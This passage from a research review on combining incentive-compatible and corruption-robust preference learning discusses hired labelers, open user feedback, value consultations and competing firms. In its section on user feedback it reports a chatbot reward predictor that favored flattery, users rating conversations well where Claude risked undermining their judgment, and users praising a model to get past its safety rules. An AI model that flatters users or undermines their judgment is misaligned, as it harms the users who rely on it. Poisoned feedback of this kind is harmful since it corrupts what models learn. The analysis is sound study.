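There is still a good case for some filtering. One labeler in the data that Ghafouri and colleagues studied rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Discarding the first labeler's three ratings silences nobody, because they do not seem to express a view.

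The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these cases the person had no real preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot, depending on which considerations came to mind. The ratings in those 14 cases still carry some information, so discarding them is harder to justify. The researchers classified the cases using their own judgment, and because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, they could not estimate how common ratings without a real preference are overall.

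Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. This method compares people's answers with their own earlier ones instead of with the majority's, so it is much fairer to dissenters. In the 90-to-10 example, the developer could ask all 100 people again. If everyone shares a true gap of 2.2, only about one of the ten who chose B should choose it again. If the ten prefer B as strongly as the others prefer A, about nine of them should. Repetition would not expose vandals, who can choose B every time.

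## Which guarantee does a shared AI need, and can it have both?

A developer can rarely tell which labelers are careless, strategic or hostile, but usually knows who the labelers are as a group and what they stand to gain. That is often enough to choose between the guarantees. Some settings require both, and a few learning rules can provide both.

### What the developer needs to know

Which guarantee a shared AI needs depends mostly on whether labelers have a stake in the trained model. A worker who will never use the model gains nothing by steering it, so a strategyproof learning rule would sacrifice welfare to remove a motive the worker doesn't have. That worker may still rush, and a corruption-robust method limits the damage from careless labels. If labelers do have a stake, even people who would never sabotage the model may exaggerate their preferences.

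How much labelers know about the learning rule also matters. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, surveys research on people who change their own data to get a better decision, such as loan applicants who open extra credit accounts. Theorists often assume that these people know the decision rule completely, which Podimata considers far from the truth. The survey doesn't cover false labels, but labelers probably know even less about how a model learns from them. Their ignorance protects some rules more than others. Under the mean, they only need to realize that exaggerating moves the result their way. Under the geometric median, the best lie depends on which settings divide the other labelers, and few people would know which ones do.

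The developer should then ask whether most labelers are likely to be honest. Corruption bounds are useful only when ε is small, and even the median fails once half the reports are arbitrary. If most labelers have a reason to misreport, the developer has to remove that reason before a robust method can help.

Rewards for accuracy are an option only if the developer can check some of the answers later.

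Any limit on a person's influence also works only if the developer can tell people apart. In the earlier example, five labelers wanted settings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the median was 0.4. If the labeler at 0.6 opens two more accounts and reports 0.6 from all three, the median becomes 0.6. All seven reports state someone's real preference, so strategyproofness does not prevent this.

The table applies these facts to four typical settings, though individual projects will differ.

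| | Hired labelers | Open user feedback | Public consultation on an AI's values | Several firms training one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the model | Usually little | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Knowledge of the rule | Partial | Little | Often good | Good |
| Can the developer expect most to be honest? | Yes, though effort varies | Probably | Not if exaggeration pays | Not if they compete |
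| Checkable truth | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
| Payment and identity | Both possible | Often neither | Identity checks possible | Both possible |
| Main need | Corruption robustness and pay for effort | Both guarantees, and better questions | Incentive compatibility, then robustness | Incentive compatibility through payments, then robustness |

### Hired labelers

Most of the documented misbehavior among hired labelers looks like an attempt to save effort. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for having an AI do the work. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes a similar problem at Scale AI, a training data company that was supposed to provide experts to train Google's models. Between March 2023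 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot, and in many cases they still got paid.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, in which people from several countries compare chatbot answers. The researchers asked labelers to explain 28% of their choices in writing, and they removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks. Some had copied and pasted their explanations or seemed to have used AI to write them. The researchers call this "active adversarial behavior", but copying and using AI also save time, so this behavior is weak evidence that anyone wanted to change what the model learned.

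There is little evidence that hired labelers misreport to steer a model. Rawat names ideology as a possible motive, alongside inattention and strategy, and points out that a platform's contracting process also determines whose preferences the developer sees. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because a labeler who consistently pushes a false view looks honest.

Corruption robustness is therefore the main need here. The developer knows who submitted each label, so it can repeat questions, include some with known answers, and estimate ε from the results. But it should not treat labels from a chatbot as random noise, because labelers who use the same chatbot will make the same mistakes, which don't cancel out. They will also agree unusually often, so a scheme that pays for agreement could reward them.

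### Open user feedback

The developer usually hasn't vetted its users, and they care about the answers they get. But the best-documented problems with their feedback do not involve lying.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a deployed chatbot whose uses include role-play and image generation. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these predictions agreed well with the developers' usual reward model, but they proved too biased to use as a training target:

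- Users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, and rated the final answer instead. The predictor therefore favored long answers over useful questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the predictor favored flattery.
- Approval rates varied between uses, so the predictor could do well by recognizing the type of request without judging the answer.

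After a failed experiment, the developers used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

A strategyproof rule would not fix any of this, because the users were already sincere. A corruption bound would not help much either, because these biases affect a large share of the ratings, which would make ε too high.

Users can sincerely approve of AI behavior that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users tended to rate conversations favorably when Anthropic's Claude risked undermining their judgment. The ratings covered whole conversations, and the researchers could not tell how the same users would have rated a better answer. Still, a developer who trained on such ratings might reinforce behavior that users would later regret.

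Some users give feedback with an ulterior motive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined public logs of chatbot conversations and found that many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. The users praised the model to encourage it to do harmful tasks. They were probably trying to influence the next reply, not a future model, but if a developer trained on the praise, it could have the same effect as a hostile label.

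*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to judge feedback from users nobody has vetted. The developer shows each user answers from two models, one of which it knows to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. Suppose attentive users choose the better model 80% of the time. Someone who chooses it 65% of the time could be paying attention to half the comparisons and clicking at random on the rest, or could be attentive throughout but have unusual tastes. A strategic user could earn a high weight by choosing honestly where the better answer is obvious and lying about close calls.

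None of these studies documents users who misreport to change the next model, although such users would be hard to spot. Open feedback needs both guarantees because strategic and hostile users can contribute to it, but the more pressing problem is that sincere ratings often don't measure what developers need to know. Until developers can fix that and limit each real person's influence, they have good reason to keep user ratings as a secondary signal.

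### A public consultation on an AI's values

People take part in a consultation because they have a stake in the result. The organizers will often have to publish the rule for combining answers, and they have no external truth against which to check a participant's stated values. If they average the answers, everyone whose ideal differs from the expected result has a reason to exaggerate. The share of corrupt answers could then approach 100%, far more than any corruption bound covers.

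There is little direct evidence of strategic misreporting in consultations about AI. The experiments of Puppe and Rollmann and of Louis, Núñez and Xefteris are the closest substitute, but people might exaggerate less in a consultation of thousands than in the experiments' groups of five. A large consultation might also attract campaigns that tell supporters how to answer, which the experiments did not allow for. An and Du list resistance to strategic coalitions as an open problem. They ask whether researchers could model a coalition by its size, limited information and members' imperfect reasoning, instead of allowing it to change the data arbitrarily.

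People may also use a vote to express something that isn't on the ballot. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, gives the example of an Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon. By Eliaz's account, Israeli Arabs clearly preferred Barak but chose not to vote because they wanted to punish him for mistreating them. Someone who gives a false answer to protest against the AI company or the consultation itself is doing something similar. A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to lie to get a better policy, but these people want something else, so the organizers have to count them toward ε.

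This setting mainly requires incentive compatibility, together with identity checks that give each person one vote. VCG charges people for influence, which would give richer participants more say, so voting rules and medians suit a consultation better. These methods also tolerate some hostile participants, whom the organizers should expect.

### Several firms training one model

Firms that pool their data want a good model, but they may also want their competitors to have a bad one. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, model firms whose reward rises with the errors in other firms' models and falls with the errors in their own. The firms send updates, rather than preference labels, to a central server.

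A firm can mislead the others and still learn the correct answer itself. Suppose three firms want to know the average of some quantity, and their own data give 10, 12 and 14. If they all report honestly, the server announces an average of 12. If the first firm reports 40 instead, the server announces 22, which misleads the other two. The first firm can still recover the correct average by replacing its 40 with 10. Dorner and colleagues show that firms often have an incentive to distort their updates so heavily that collaboration becomes useless.

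The proposed remedy is a penalty system resembling peer prediction. Firms that appear to manipulate their updates pay the others, and if everyone is honest the expected payments cancel out, so firms don't lose by joining. When the task is to estimate an average, the server can send noisier results to suspected cheats instead of using payments. The resulting accuracy is close to that of full cooperation. If the server instead treats the dishonest firms as fully malicious, the best possible guarantee includes an error that depends on their share and does not shrink as more firms join.

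This evidence comes from theory and from simulations on handwriting and Twitter data. There is little evidence on how often real firms misreport, but competition gives them a plausible motive. Payment rules such as the one by Sun, Chen and colleagues are more practical here than in the other three settings, because the developer knows who the firms are and can write penalties into a contract. The developer still needs robustness, because if ten firms supply equal amounts of data, one compromised firm corrupts 10% of it.

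### How the guarantees combine

Under a strategyproof rule, a self-interested labeler has no reason to lie, whatever the other labelers report and even if some of them are hostile. If the self-interested labelers then report honestly, ε needs to cover only the careless and hostile labelers.

Suppose 30% of labelers are strategic, 2% are hostile, and the rest are honest under any rule, and that everyone supplies the same number of labels. The developer has to plan for ε = 0.32 without incentives for honesty, but only ε = 0.02 with a strategyproof rule. The table shows how this changes bounds that grow at the three rates in the earlier theorems, ignoring constants.

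| Growth of the bound | ε = 0.32 | ε = 0.02 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.32 | 0.02 | 16 times |
| √ε | 0.57 | 0.14 | 4 times |
| ε^(1/4) | 0.75 | 0.38 | 2 times |

The 0.32 figure assumes that strategic labelers might submit anything. If they only exaggerate a reward gap of 1 to 2, about 15% of their labels change. The corrupt share is then about 6.5%, and incentives help less.

Adding a filter to a strategyproof rule doesn't always provide this benefit, because discarding unusual reports can make lying worthwhile again, as it does with the trimmed mean. Checking accounts before anyone submits a label is safer, because a labeler's answers can't affect the check. Without such a check, a single rule has to provide both guarantees. The bounds in the table assume one true reward, so when people disagree, the developer has to define corruption as a departure from each labeler's own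 preferences.

Majority voting meets these conditions when each query has two options and the learner knows how everyone would vote. With 100 voters, two hostile ones can stop an honest majority from winning only if the honest vote splits 50 to 48. If the developer had to treat 32 votes as arbitrary, even an honest majority of 50 to 18 might not win.

Random dictatorship also combines the guarantees. If the developer picks a labeler at random for each query, the two hostile people decide 2% of queries, and the honest labelers' average reward falls by at most 2% of the range between the best and worst possible rewards. A 2% chance that a saboteur decides might be acceptable for questions of style, but it is much worse when the query concerns something dangerous. Even with nobody hostile, the rule lost 26% of the achievable welfare on the Community Alignment data.

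### When honesty depends on other people

Peer prediction and many other payment schemes make honesty a best choice for a labeler only if the other labelers are honest. Hostile labelers break that condition, so the developer can't assume that strategic labelers will stay honest.

Suppose a scheme pays labelers for agreeing with a random peer. A labeler who prefers answer B thinks a peer has a 52% chance of preferring it too, so she expects to earn slightly more by reporting B. If 5% of labelers always choose A, the chance that a peer reports B falls to 0.95 × 52%, or 49.4%, and she can now expect to earn more by reporting A. If others in the same position switch too, reports of B become rarer, and people who were more confident about B also gain a reason to switch. A hostile 5% of labelers can therefore make much more than 5% of the labels false.

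Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) study this combination of strategic and hostile workers in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*. Their simplest scheme pays each worker according to how much their reports reveal about a random peer's reports. In the earlier example of two labelers who agree 72.6% of the time, it pays 0.226 units, the same as the scheme that subtracts chance agreement. With many workers and tasks, a worker can gain at most about four times the fraction of workers who are hostile by lying. If 2% are hostile, that is 0.08 units, about a third of the honest payment. Above about 5.6%, the bound is larger than the whole honest payment, so it guarantees nothing.

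They fix this by calculating the payments with a robust learning algorithm, which treats each peer's reports as a separate batch and estimates the usual pattern of agreement even if some batches are false. The possible gain from lying shrinks to zero as the numbers of workers and tasks increase. However, the theorem they rely on allows at most one hostile worker in 900, so it would not cover the 2% in this example. A better learning algorithm would raise that limit. The model also assumes that workers care only about pay.

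Some schemes that depend on other people tolerate many more hostile participants. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) considers participants who submit whole classifiers, which the scheme scores against each other. If the honest participants' classifiers are as accurate as possible, honesty remains the best strategy when up to half of the participants are hostile. The limit is lower when the honest classifiers are less accurate. For example, it falls to a third if the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time on each of two classes and the honest ones are wrong 30% of the time.

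Large groups may also reduce the problem. Gradwohl and Reingold (2014) note in *Fault tolerance in large games* that an equilibrium generally gives no guarantee when some players are irrational or collude, but they show that certain large games have some built-in tolerance to such behavior. A developer would have to check that its own scheme is one of these games.

### What approximate strategyproofness leaves open

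Most practical rules for learning from comparisons are at best η-strategyproof, so a labeler may still gain up to η by lying. The combination argument then needs an extra assumption, that strategic labelers won't lie for a gain that small. If all of the 30% lie, their labels can be as false as before, and ε returns to 0.32. A small η limits each labeler's gain but not how much their lies distort the data, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people and a mean.

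The developer therefore needs lying to carry some disadvantage greater than η. Even under an exactly strategyproof rule, some people will misreport because they lose nothing by it, and others may exaggerate because they don't understand the rule. A developer should explain a strategyproof rule clearly, although they may prefer to keep a manipulable one secret.

The median rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues is a natural candidate for combining the two guarantees in preference learning. But their welfare bound assumes that every labeler is honest or plays a weakly dominant strategy, so it doesn't cover saboteurs.

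### Other fields have faced the same mixture

Economists and computer scientists have both designed systems for groups that contain faulty and self-interested members. Eliaz considers a planner who knows that at most f players are faulty, but not which ones or what they will do. The planner wants a scheme in which each non-faulty player does best by following the plan if the other non-faulty players do too, no matter who the faulty players are or how they act. If f is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If f equals the number of other players, following the plan must be best whatever the others do, as strategyproofness requires. A developer who expects two hostile labelers in 100 could aim for f = 2, a much weaker requirement than strategyproofness.

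Eliaz also requires the outcome to remain acceptable when up to f players deviate, so the definition covers both incentives and robustness. Given two conditions on the planner's goal, a scheme that meets this definition exists for n players if n is at least three and f is less than n/2 − 1. With 100 players, f can be as high as 48. But the proof assumes that the players know each other's preferences. A few firms that have worked together for years might roughly know them, but strangers who rate a chatbot don't.

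Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, built a working system on similar ideas. "BAR" stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Their system lets people back up files on each other's computers, but they may be tempted to use other people's storage without offering their own. Traditional methods treat every departure from the rules as a fault and require a limit on the number of faults. Aiyer and colleagues argue that this can't work when everyone might gain by cheating. They make following the rules each self-interested participant's best choice, so the system tolerates any number of self-interested participants. With n participants, up to (n − 2)/3 can be Byzantine, which is 166 in a dormitory of 500 students, one of the settings they had in mind.

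*Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* (2020) explains why this works. Participants who have an incentive to follow the rules can count as honest, so the system only has to tolerate the Byzantine ones. The argument assumes that rational participants follow the rules whenever doing so is an equilibrium, that they do not collude, and that they expect Byzantine participants to do them as much harm as possible. A strategyproof learning rule makes the last assumption unnecessary, since honesty is a best choice whatever anyone else does. Collusion still matters because Aiyer and colleagues count people who collude as Byzantine, so a campaign that coordinates 30% of the labelers would bring ε back to 0.32.

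Aiyer and colleagues also assume that participants follow the rules when cheating brings no gain, because cheating takes effort. That is reasonable when cheating means modifying software, but a false label takes no more effort than a true one. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic models for cryptocurrencies, describes a related model that divides participants into obedient, faulty, strategic and adversarial types. These categories fit labelers better, because they separate people who make mistakes from people who want to do harm.

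The backup system relies on a trusted authority that controls who can join and gives each member a single identity. Without this, nobody could justify a limit on the number of Byzantine participants. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019) argues that a system anyone can join cannot generally be secure if every participant is either Byzantine or rational. The paper is about systems such as Bitcoin, but open user feedback has a similar weakness. An outsider could pay users to mislabel, and a strategyproof learning rule would not deter those users, because it removes only the gain from getting a policy they prefer.

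### The cost of assuming the worst

Treating every suspect labeler as hostile would let a developer avoid thinking about motives, but research on image classifiers suggests that it can reduce accuracy. Adversarial training prepares a classifier for an attacker who makes small changes to images to make it misidentify them. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) compared adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained classifier was 79.8% accurate, compared with 93.1% for the ordinary one.

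Adversarial training also prepared the classifier for a harsher opponent than it might meet. The trained classifier's accuracy was 45.5% against an attacker who would accept any error. It averaged 58.5% against attackers who gained from only three wrong answers for each class, and 69.9% against those who gained from only one. Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore propose training against a chosen set of plausible motives. In their experiments, this protected much better against self-interested opponents than adversarial training did, and it usually preserved more accuracy on unaltered images. A larger set of motives is safer because it is more likely to include the opponent's real one, but it reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

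These attackers altered inputs, not labels, so the 13-point gap doesn't show how much performance is lost by making preference learning robust. The closest evidence about labels is the earlier comparison, where plain DPO outperformed two robust methods when the labels had no added noise. A developer who knew that labelers wanted shorter answers could similarly guard against false labels that favor brevity and trust the rest. With a strategyproof rule, the developer doesn't have to guess which way people want to push the model, which is useful in a public consultation where they may push in every direction.
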